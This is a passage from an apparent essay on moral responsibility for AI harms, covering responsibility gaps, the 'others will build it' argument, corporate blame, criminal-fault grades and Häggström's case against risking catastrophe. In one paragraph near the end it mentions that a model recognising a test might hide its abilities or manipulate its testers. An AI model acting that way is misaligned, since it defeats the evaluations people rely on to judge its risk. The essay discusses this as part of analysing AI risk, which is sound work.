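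*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a prisoner on death row who can be spared only if a clemency board and then the governor agree. The board refuses, and the prisoner dies and later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his life, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board. By the strict standard neither is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. If the rule instead let either of them spare the prisoner alone, both could have prevented his death and both would be responsible, which the paper calls *diffusion*. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether its safety board and its chief executive must agree to stop a release, or whether either can stop it alone.

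In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that diffusion is hard to avoid when people decide in turn and can see earlier moves. With two people, the only way to rule it out is to let one of them dictate the result. With more, every procedure that rules it out is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group's earlier moves always leave one person with a free choice among all the options. Jiang and Naumov show that some procedures avoid both diffusion and gaps, but that checking whether a large procedure does so is computationally very hard.

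A company probably should not try to avoid diffusion in every case. Both papers treat it as undesirable because each person can blame the others. But if responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people, as Kiener and Zimmerman hold, giving a second person the power to stop a dangerous release does not make the first any less responsible, and it provides another chance to stop the release. The gap in the clemency case also seems to come from the strict standard. The board voted to let the prisoner die, and the chance that the governor would have refused clemency is a poor excuse for not trying to save him.

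### "If we stop, others will build it"

The *replaceability argument* is the defence that if one had not done something, someone else would have, with the same or worse results. It is popular in AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics project, cites a report that Elon Musk has said he might as well try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence if someone is going to build it anyway. Companies that present themselves as careful can make a stronger version of the argument:

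1. If we stop, somebody else will build the same kind of system.
2. They will build it less safely than we would.
3. So our building it makes the outcome no worse, and probably better.
4. Nobody deserves blame for an act that makes the outcome no worse.

The argument can be a good one. A careful company at the front of the field might find dangers that a careless one would miss, and if it withdrew, its customers and staff might move to the careless one. But the strength of the argument depends heavily on the kind of harm. If the company in the hospital case had held back, a rival's agent might have caused some other disaster, but it is very unlikely that it would have disabled the same hospital on the same day, so the ten patients would probably have lived. The argument works better for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the victims would be the same whoever built the system.

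There is good evidence that one company's withdrawal would not end the race. The US government commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, which found that competition was pushing the leading labs to invest in more capable systems at the expense of safety. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American companies because it seemed to have caught up with theirs. But the first premise covers only whether somebody will build the system, and the danger also depends on how soon. A company that joins the race may bring the danger forward by months, leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

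A company that releases AI products quickly may also make its rivals hurry. Ethics Unwrapped notes that critics accused OpenAI of creating an "AI arms race" by releasing products so quickly, and that Microsoft called the pace of its own chatbot release "frantic". A company that helped to start a race can't treat the race as something it had no part in causing. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes a similar point about two gunmen who agree to shoot the same man. Either shot would kill him, so by the time they fire, neither can save him by holding back. But each acted wrongly earlier by agreeing to the plan, which made the other likely to shoot.

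Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" gives a reason to hold a company partly responsible even if it speeds things up only a little. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later the bandits become uneasy about the harm they are doing, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm to each villager. His argument applies to a company that adds a little to the danger, but not to one that adds nothing because a rival would fully take its place.

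It is hard for a company to judge the second premise fairly about itself. The premise has some support. According to Ethics Unwrapped, two researchers who tried to get DeepSeek's model to help with crime and other harmful activities succeeded every time, though that is evidence about one model's resistance to misuse, not about everything its maker does. Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, said as he left that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If five labs each claim to be safer than whichever of the other four would replace them, at least one is wrong, because the least careful lab is not safer than any of the others. More than one might be right, but outsiders need evidence to tell which.

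The fourth premise may be false even if the first three are true. Parfit rejected something like it in 1984. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) sets out Parfit's case. Two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because the two together harm the man. They are the smallest group such that he would have been unharmed if none of them had acted. Petersson looks instead to each shot's causal connection with the death, because he thinks belonging to a group can't be what makes the act wrong. Christopher Kutz, by contrast, holds people accountable for what they take part in, even if their own part makes no difference.

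By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind about his earlier argument. He wrote that "the mistake was mine", and that one never needs to appeal to what people do together. But he thought that blame should depend on what people intended and tried to do, so two gunmen who knew nothing of each other are both as guilty as any murderer. The case closest to an AI race is the one where each gunman is certain that the other will fire, and they have made no agreement. Neither then intends to shorten the man's life, and Parfit says we have to ask why they shot.

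Ethics Unwrapped repeats a story about a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could go on building it, he replied that in the meantime he had "a nice house and car". He might have been able to argue that someone else would do the work if he quit, but that was not his reason. A company that builds AI because it would do so more safely than others has a better answer, and it should be able to point to what it does differently.

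The measures of causation give different results for the fourth premise. If a company is rightly certain that a rival would have caused the same catastrophe, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives it a blameworthiness of zero. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives it a degree of responsibility of 1/2 with one rival waiting and 1/6 with five, so being replaceable reduces its responsibility but never removes it. Courts give replaceability the least weight, and hold David fully liable for shooting Pamela although the poison would have killed her anyway. For blame, the courts' approach seems the most accurate when it is only a guess that someone else would have caused the harm, as it usually is. But it is too harsh on someone who steps in to make an unavoidable harm smaller.

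Every company in the race can also make this argument. Suppose that five labs would all prefer that everybody stopped, but each expects the other four to carry on. Each then has the fisherman's excuse, which rests on the behaviour of the other four, who have the same excuse. Parfit's 1988 paper suggests what they should do. If a lab would lose nothing by holding back, it should do so on the slightest chance that enough of the others will. If holding back alone would make things worse, for instance by leaving the field to careless labs, each lab needs to find out what the others will do.

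Labs are better placed than fishermen to do this, because there are few of them and they can talk to one another. A lab that sincerely relies on the replaceability argument could say publicly what would make it stop, and support limits that bind its competitors as well as itself. If it opposes every such limit, it helps keep the argument's first premise true. It may have honest objections to a particular limit, such as that nobody could check whether a foreign rival was obeying it, but then it should be able to say what kind of limit it would accept.

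## Companies, industries and the people in them

The replaceability argument treats an AI lab much like a person who could have acted differently. Whether a company can really be at fault matters most when none of its staff seems to have done anything very wrong, as may have happened at OpenAI before the July 2026 break-in.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) discusses an older case of this kind. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company running it had been sloppy from top to bottom. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, because the law required that an individual be found liable first.

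List points out that the company isn't necessarily to blame just because nobody else is. People might be injured in a freak stampede in a town centre through no fault of the pedestrians, the police or the council. It would make no sense to blame the crowd just to have someone to blame. A company can be at fault only if it has something that the crowd lacks.

### What makes a group an agent

Peter French argued in 1984 that some groups are especially suitable for blame because of how they are organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind groups that have procedures for making decisions rationally, enforce stricter standards of conduct than society at large, and give people defined roles with certain powers. Such a group is more than a list of its members, and David Cooper had made the related point that it can survive a complete change of membership. An AI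 company that released a dangerous system three years ago is the same company today, even if everyone who approved the release has left.

Christian List and Philip Pettit set more abstract conditions for a *group agent*, an organisation whose decision procedure lets it hold aims and beliefs of its own. It needs something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to pursue the goals in light of the beliefs. Collins and de Haan give the example of the oil company BP. If BP behaves as though lower safety standards will increase profits, and is disposed to accept what follows from that, then it believes that they will.

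List accepts that even a thermostat can meet this low standard. To be fit for blame, a group agent must also be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them. It must have access to the information it needs for those judgements, and it must control what it does.

Control is the hardest of these conditions to establish. List and Pettit argue that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain how a group could have it. On Kendy Hess's account, a company acts freely when it acts from its own motives and responds to reasons. A company that would delay a release if its tests showed a serious danger seems to have control in this sense.

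Awkwardly, the condition implies that a company with no way of acting on what its tests show might be less fit for blame than a better-run rival. List proposes keeping such companies out of dangerous work by requiring powerful organisations to show, before they get a licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. On this view, the ferry company should not have been allowed to operate if it could not show this.

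### A decision that nobody supports

When a group votes on linked questions, its beliefs can differ from those of its members. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose the company's policy is to release a model if and only if the model has no dangerous abilities, its safeguards work and its monitoring is ready. Three directors vote on each condition, and the results determine whether the company releases the model.

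| | No dangerous abilities? | Safeguards work? | Monitoring ready? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model even though all three directors think it shouldn't. A cleverer form of majority voting wouldn't be enough to prevent this kind of problem. List explains that a group that follows the majority on each of several linked questions can't be sure its views will be consistent. He concludes that there is no general way to pass a group's responsibility on to its members.

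The example is good evidence that a company's decision need not reflect what its directors think, but weaker evidence that the company can be to blame when its directors are not. Each director might reasonably accept being outvoted on one of the conditions for release. But if the directors can see the whole table, they know that all of them think the release is a mistake, and it is hard to excuse them for letting it go ahead. The people who wrote the policy may also be at fault for leaving out a final check.

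### Whether any blame is left over for the group

Individualists deny that a group can be to blame in its own right. H. D. Lewis wrote in 1948 that collective responsibility was "barbarous", because people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. He also objected that it blames people for what others did. That is a good reason not to blame the ferry company's ticket clerks for the sinking, but it is less clearly a reason not to blame the company.

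Ludwig (2019) argues in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* that any blame we assign to a group must come down to blame for its members, with none left over. When the US Supreme Court rules on a case, all that happens is that each justice contributes by voting. Similarly, a company can't change unless the people in it do. So if a company could be to blame without any of its members having to act differently, Ludwig thinks blaming it would be pointless.

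List compares a company to a person, whose visual cortex and muscles contribute to an action but don't themselves perform it. He also notes that a legal system can fine a company or restrict its operations. These penalties give managers a reason to change how the company works, even if none of them was at fault. This seems to answer Ludwig's worry that blaming a company would be pointless, though Ludwig could reply that a fine only makes the company liable, and that liability doesn't require blame.

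The disagreement affects individuals less than one might expect. List thinks people can be to blame for the part they knowingly and voluntarily play in what a group does, whether they carry out its decisions as managers, authorise them as directors or shareholders, or design the organisation as founders. An executive therefore can't escape blame on either view just by saying the company did it.

An AI company such as OpenAI may well be a group agent, since it has leaders, policies and a security team with the authority to open an investigation. The AI industry is not a group agent, because its companies compete and have no common procedure for making decisions. Nothing therefore counts as the industry's own belief about a risk. The same is true of "humanity", which people sometimes accuse of rushing into AI. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised collection of people can be to blame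 for failing to organise. Otherwise, "the AI industry" and "humanity" are shorthand for many companies and people, some much more at fault than others.

### Dividing a group's blame among its members

Collins and de Haan distinguish three rules for deciding what each member of a group is to blame for. Under the *portion* rule, members are to blame only for their own separate parts. Under the *overlap* rule, they are also to blame for some of what the other members did. Under the *full scope* rule, each member is to blame for everything the group is to blame for. All three rules leave open how much blame each person deserves.

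Ludwig argues that the portion rule can't be right when people set out to do harm together. Suppose ten men beat another man to death, all landing equally hard blows. If each were responsible for only a tenth of the death, they could reduce their blame by recruiting more attackers, and with a million attackers each would bear almost no blame. Ludwig thinks each is as much to blame as if he had killed the man alone, because each intended the death and relied on the others' blows much as a gunman relies on his gun. They would be no less to blame if nine attackers would have been enough, just as a gunman who fires two pistols at once is no less to blame if one bullet would have been enough.

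Christopher Kutz defended the full scope rule in 2000 with what he called the *complicity principle*. Under this principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong or a harm are accountable for what the others do, and for what they all do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". They are accountable because each is doing their part in what they see as a common project. Kutz excludes acts that don't fit any plausible version of the shared goal, and unintended results that nobody could reasonably have expected. He accepts that some participants are less to blame than others, for instance because they didn't understand the harm.

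Collins and de Haan think that this principle makes people to blame for too much, and they have three objections:

- Kutz justifies it by saying that the group's actions express each member's own will. But members of a group rarely want and tolerate exactly the same things, so what the group does may express some members' wills only partly.
- It ignores how people pursue the goal. One looter runs down the street shouting that the shops are there for the taking, and another slips into a shop that others have already broken open. Kutz gives both the same scope.
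- It ignores what people know about each other. Three siblings want to protect a fourth from a bully. Two of them tell him off, and the eldest, without their knowledge, beats him up. Kutz makes all three accountable for the beating, though not to the same degree.

They propose that a member's scope grows with how far the members share intentions, how much they influence one another, and how much common knowledge they have of both. The portion rule applies if all three are absent, and the full scope rule applies if all three are as strong as possible. Most real groups are in between, so their members are to blame for their own contributions and for some of other people's.

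On this account, influence includes influence a person failed to use. If someone could reasonably have persuaded a colleague not to do something harmful and didn't try, the colleague's action also falls within that person's scope.

### A chief executive, a safety researcher and a cleaner

In the hospital case, the company's chief executive intended the release, had power over nearly everyone who worked on it, and knew roughly what they were all doing. The executive therefore comes close to meeting the full scope rule. Even things the executive didn't order, such as a manager's decision to shorten the testing, fall within the executive's scope if an instruction from the executive would have prevented them.

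The responsibility of a safety researcher at the same company is harder to judge. The researcher knows a good deal about the agent and about what colleagues intend, but might not want it released yet. If the researcher tested and approved the agent, and the executive relied on that approval, then the researcher influenced the release and is partly to blame for it, as well as for any carelessness in the tests. If the researcher instead reported a danger and argued against the release, they would be responsible for much less, because they did not share the intention to release the agent and used what influence they had to oppose it. The researcher's work may even have made the agent safer and contributed nothing to the deaths.

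The company's cleaner probably just wants to earn a living. Collins and de Haan cite Hess's observation that most employees of large companies don't intend any of the company's goals. The cleaner has no influence over the release, and knowing in general terms that the company builds AI agents is only a weak form of common knowledge. The portion rule applies, and the cleaner's portion is cleaning the offices, which isn't blameworthy.

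A person can be to blame for only one act and still deserve a lot of blame for it. For example, an engineer who secretly deleted a bad test result might be to blame only for that deletion, since no colleague knew about it or wanted it, but that blame could be severe.

One result of the proposal looks unfair. A researcher who makes an effort to learn what the company is doing has a larger scope than a colleague who deliberately avoids finding out. Collins and de Haan can reduce the unfairness, because they judge the degree of blame partly by what a person could have known. An employee from whom the company withheld information therefore has a better excuse than one who chose not to find out.

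The cleaner is a harder case for Ludwig's view. He thinks that people who foresee a harm as a side effect of what they intentionally do together are each as much to blame as if they had acted alone. On this view, a cleaner who had read the founder's public estimate of a 10% chance of disaster might seem as much to blame as the founder. Ludwig doesn't draw this conclusion, but in his paper he sets aside the roles and chains of command in organisations, which one would need to consider to distinguish the cleaner's blame from the founder's.

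### Two rival labs

Suppose two labs each cut safety testing to keep up with the other, and one releases a system that causes a catastrophe. The labs have no shared plan, but both know they influence each other. On Collins and de Haan's account, what they are to blame for overlaps, so the lab whose system did no harm is to blame for some of its rival's haste.

For Ludwig, how much blame each person bears would depend on the kind of harm. He imagines ten men at an aquarium who each earn a dollar for every bucket of water they pour into a tank. They are not working together, but each can see that a toddler has fallen in and will drown when the tank is full. They carry on, and the child drowns. Ludwig holds each man fully to blame, because the death can't be divided into ten smaller harms. In another example, twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car. Each is to blame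 only for their own theft, because the total loss is the sum of the twenty thefts.

If each lab's agents break into a different company, the labs are like the bystanders at the armoured car. A catastrophe that happened because the race left no time for testing is closer to the drowning, but not quite the same. Every bucket raises the water whatever the other men do, while one lab's haste only puts pressure on the other, which could have refused to hurry. So partial overlap seems fairer to the lab whose system did no harm than full blame for the catastrophe.

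### The excuses AI developers give

Most people who build AI systems are neither chief executives nor cleaners. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that developers are central to the science and business of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Building on Dennis Thompson's and Helen Nissenbaum's work on many hands, they examine the excuses that developers offer. A summary of the paper, Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, lists four:

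| Excuse | What developers say | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | They answer only for the intended use of a system, not for misuse. | If they foresee misuse, they should at least design against it. |
| Ignorance | They can't predict how others will use the system. | They choose and refine the data, so they are the best placed to anticipate misuse. |
| Compulsion | The company told them to do it. | They often have discretion, for example over a model's parameters and thresholds. |
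| Inevitability | Harms such as bias and lost jobs are an unavoidable part of progress. | If a harm is coming anyway, there is more reason to reduce it. |

The reply about misuse seems right, because a person can be to blame for a harm they foresaw but didn't intend, as the men at the aquarium are. The reply to ignorance is weaker, because it depends on who is making the excuse. Someone who prepared data for a general-purpose model may have had no real chance of anticipating its use in a hospital, even if they were better placed to do so than anyone else.

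Compulsion can be a partial excuse. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the more a person would lose by refusing, the less blameworthy they are, so someone who could easily find another good job has only a small excuse. A sought-after engineer therefore has a weaker excuse than one whose visa depends on the employer.

A more general excuse is "I am just an engineer". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) replies that technology often shapes society much as laws and elections do. Traffic engineers, for example, were never simply optimising streets for everybody's benefit, whatever they believed. This is a good answer to developers who think their work has nothing to do with politics, but it doesn't show that they are to blame for all its political effects.

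Evidence about what developers think is mixed. Griffin, Green and Welie drew on twelve earlier studies, according to Devdiscourse. Some developers admitted they had never seriously considered how their code might affect society. Others had strong convictions but had stopped raising concerns because they expected managers to ignore them. A few had deliberately written poor code when asked to build something unethical.

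Tricia Griffin also interviewed more than forty senior developers for her doctoral thesis. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says many of them saw the ethical side of what they were asked to do but lacked the tools or the support to decide well. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives, but thinks developers should still account for their own choices.

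Griffin's example is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. She points out that somebody set those parameters, yet the public discussion left the developers out. They may have had a good excuse, such as instructions from officials who hid the purpose, but they would have to give that excuse before anyone could judge it.

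### Whether to shame people who work at AI labs

Some people who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone want to stigmatise the employees of AI companies as well as criticise the companies, and to welcome back employees who leave and speak out. They argue that warnings sound insincere if the people who give them stay friendly with those creating the danger. They credit stigma with helping to end slavery and to restrict landmines and chemical weapons, and doubt that governments will enforce limits on AI unless the public sees breaking them as shameful. They also say that AI developers are clever people who have heard the arguments, and whose own chief executives have acknowledged the risk.

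Others, including some who are just as worried about AI, think this is a mistake. They distinguish between doing something terrible and being a terrible person. Many employees don't believe their work is so dangerous, and some took the job because they hoped to make AI safer. Calling such people evil may end the conversations that could change their minds, and may put off undecided members of the public. Opponents of stigma point to militant vegans, whose accusations of murder seem to have converted few meat-eaters. Supporters of stigma reply that most people eat meat but very few build AI, so the public has less reason to take the accusation personally.

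Whether employees deserve to be shamed is a separate question from whether shaming them would work. On the first question, Collins and de Haan's account counts against treating everyone at a lab alike, because it gives the executive, the researcher and the cleaner such different scopes. A researcher who has good reason to think the work reduces the danger is also much less to blame than one who expects a catastrophe and stays for the salary. But a sincere belief isn't enough, because a researcher who never looked into the danger has no better excuse than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's lazy doctor.

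Both sides of the debate over whether shaming would work rely mainly on analogies to slavery and veganism, which are rather distant from AI. Griffin's interviews suggest one danger. If developers already have few people they can discuss their doubts with, ostracism from outside could leave them with only their colleagues to talk to. Critics can lower this risk by condemning particular acts, such as approving a release without proper tests. The person who approved it can then dispute the facts or offer an excuse, and the critic can withdraw a mistaken charge much more easily than after calling somebody evil.

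## How culpable builders are when they foresee the danger

How much blame someone deserves for approving a dangerous release depends on what they expected to follow from it. American criminal lawyers have standard terms for this. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on for their own laws, distinguishes four grades of fault. Applied to a harmful result, from the most serious to the least, they are:

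- *Purpose*: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- *Negligence*: the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

The last two also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation.

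The founder in the hospital case hoped the agent would be useful but thought there was a 10% chance of disaster. This may be recklessness. It isn't purpose, because the founder didn't want a disaster, or knowledge, because 10% is far from practical certainty. A 10% chance of many deaths is surely substantial, so whether the founder was reckless depends on whether the risk was justified. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient, knowing that one in ten such patients dies during the operation, takes a similar risk but isn't reckless.

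### Foreseeing a harm without intending it

A builder might say in defence that nobody at the company meant any harm, and a respectable doctrine supports this kind of defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Many people think only the second may be justified.

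AI builders are more like the pilot who attacks the military target, since a catastrophe would not help their plans and would probably ruin them. But the doctrine never excuses a harm just because nobody intended it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. The good must be important enough to make up for the harm, and the person must try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer adds that keeping it small can mean taking on extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. For an AI company, that might mean losing customers to a rival during another six months of testing. A company that refuses to do this can't rely on the doctrine, even if its product would do a lot of good.

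Critics can make the opposite mistake and say that a reckless builder meant to cause harm. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. So it is better to ask what a catastrophe would have contributed to the builder's plan than to rely on how intentional it feels.

### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the risk AI companies are taking isn't justified. He imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. You would obviously refuse, since the jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

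Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability in the AI case, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asked the passengers.

He seems right about the first and third, but the larger stakes include larger benefits. Suppose everyone in the taxi has forty years left to live. A 1% chance of death shortens each passenger's life by nearly five months on average, in exchange for five minutes. If an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give everyone an extra year of healthy life, the same calculation would favour releasing it. It would not favour release if a slower and safer project could provide the same extra year, because the builder would then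 be risking everyone's life only to deliver the benefit sooner.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because a driver with a 1% chance of crashing on each trip still completes 99 in 100 safely on average.

### How much risk would be acceptable

Nobody can avoid risk entirely. Häggström would not object to a release that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. A one-in-a-million chance is much harder to dismiss. With 8 billion people alive, it amounts to

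8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He still doesn't treat the figure as decisive, since decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. The total also depends on who counts. If it includes the 10¹⁶ future people that Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates could live on Earth, the same one-in-a-million risk costs 10 billion expected lives. Häggström thinks that arguing about people in the distant future is an impractical detour when the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

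Häggström takes a threshold from *Should GPT exist?*, a 2023 blog post that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström presents this as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, but Aaronson was describing the risk he might accept in exchange for those answers, which an ordinary product release doesn't provide.

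Häggström won't give a threshold of his own, except to say that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a threshold separately to each release. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.507,

or slightly more than half. If five companies made seven releases each, each company would have created a risk of about 13%, and none of them might feel responsible for the total. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be below about 1 in 1,700.

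The calculation assumes the risks are independent, and they may not be. Perhaps the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether one widely used safety method works. If the method works, all 35 releases could be fairly safe, and the total risk would be much closer to 2% than to 50%. On the other hand, later systems are usually more capable, so their risk could be higher. Either way, a builder who defends a threshold should apply it to the whole series of releases the company expects to make.

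### Consent

Risking people's lives without asking them seems wrong, but Häggström doubts that the rule requiring doctors to get a patient's informed consent can apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that without a veto nobody could opt out, so it would be misleading to talk of informed consent.

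Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. He saw none of this happening when he wrote. Aaronson is less troubled, and asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all new technology needs a vote, but a weaker one when the risk is extinction, because early printers had no reason to think their presses might kill everybody.

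Even an election would leave problems, since one country's voters can't consent for another's. But builders who expose people to a serious risk can at least tell them how large they think it is and accept limits set by elected governments. A builder who does neither has a weak claim to be acting on everyone's behalf. Consent also can't make a foolish risk sensible. If the passengers had agreed to let the driver jump the bridge, they would have less to complain about, but the jump would still be a bad idea.

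### The check before the Trinity test

Scientists have faced a decision like this before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, starting a reaction that would burn up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was "incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). The first nuclear test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

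*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the fuller analysis by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Burning could spread through the air only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. The three found that the losses were always greater.

Häggström points out that their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which says that the model probably can't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research is needed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wiescher and Langanke date the physicists' report to the year after the test. But in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this only in the early 1950s, and fusion turned out to be less likely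 than Teller's group had assumed.

It is unclear how much risk the people in charge thought they were taking. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said that he would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. This figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe insisted that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of destroying the Earth. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations. If so, Bethe had good grounds for certainty but Compton had weaker ones, and Compton would have been more open to blame for approving the same test.

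The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that his own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He calls the chance of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

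The comparison with Trinity fails in several ways. The physicists had one well-defined mechanism to rule out, and they could compare energy gained with energy lost. There is no equivalent equation for an AI system's behaviour, so Tegmark's 90% depends much more on his assumptions than the physicists' result did on theirs. This doesn't help the builders much, because without such an equation they can't show that the risk is tiny either. Some of them have publicly given estimates above 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. The comparison does favour the builders in one way, because a bomb either goes off or doesn't, whereas a company can release a weak AI system first, study how it goes wrong and fix some of its faults before building a stronger one.

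### What would justify the risk

Häggström thinks AI leaders carry on because they expect others to build the technology anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, are overconfident, and face commercial pressure. He warns that explaining their behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. Builders have better arguments than "we were under pressure", but each needs evidence.

**Lives saved.** Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. Aaronson's example is campaigners against nuclear power, who he thinks made the world more dependent on fossil fuels while feeling sure they were saving it. But even very large benefits don't justify a large risk if waiting would reduce it. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. Suppose AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would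 then mean 60 million more deaths, but if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. To justify going faster, a builder would have to show that a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than about 0.75 percentage points, and that narrower, safer systems could not provide most of the benefit.

**Safety research.** Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers may need to build them to study it. A company using this argument should be able to name experiments it could not have done on an older model, and publish results that its rivals can use. It would also have to show that it isn't improving AI's capabilities faster than its safety. The argument supports building a model more than selling it, since researchers can study a model that the public can't use.

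A leading company may be able to raise standards across the industry. This goes further than the replaceability argument, which claims only that someone else would do the same work. Anthropic published a policy on testing for dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google followed in May 2024. This is some evidence that one company's example influenced the others, though outside pressure could also explain it. But Häggström notes that distrust of DeepMind helped to bring about OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to both Anthropic and xAI. Each new company was supposed to make AI safer, but together they made the race more crowded. To rely on this argument, a builder would have to point to something dangerous that a rival stopped doing because of the builder's influence.

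These arguments also need an estimate of the risk, and Häggström doubts that the companies' tests can provide one. Testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. Testing can itself be dangerous if the model is good at manipulating the testers. He concludes that builders should have to prove the risk is small before they release anything. No builder could prove this for certain, but it seems fair to expect stronger evidence from the people creating a risk than from those who object to it.

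### Believing the danger, or never looking

Suppose Ruth and Martin run similar AI companies. Ruth has studied the danger, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and believes the benefits justify it. Martin has never looked into it and assumes his systems are safe. Each releases a system that does terrible harm. If Ruth's risk was unjustified, she was reckless, while Martin was at most negligent. The *Model Penal Code* treats negligence as the lesser fault and allows a conviction for it only if the law defining the crime provides for that, so Martin seems to gain from not having looked.

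Ruth can't say she didn't know. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, imagines two women who put cyanide in someone's coffee. Anne thinks it is sugar, and if her mistake is innocent, she isn't to blame. Alice thinks it is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and her uncertainty doesn't excuse her. Even Gideon Rosen, who excuses more kinds of ignorance than most philosophers do, accepts this. Ruth is in Alice's position with a lower probability, but few people would serve coffee with a one-in-ten chance of being poisoned.

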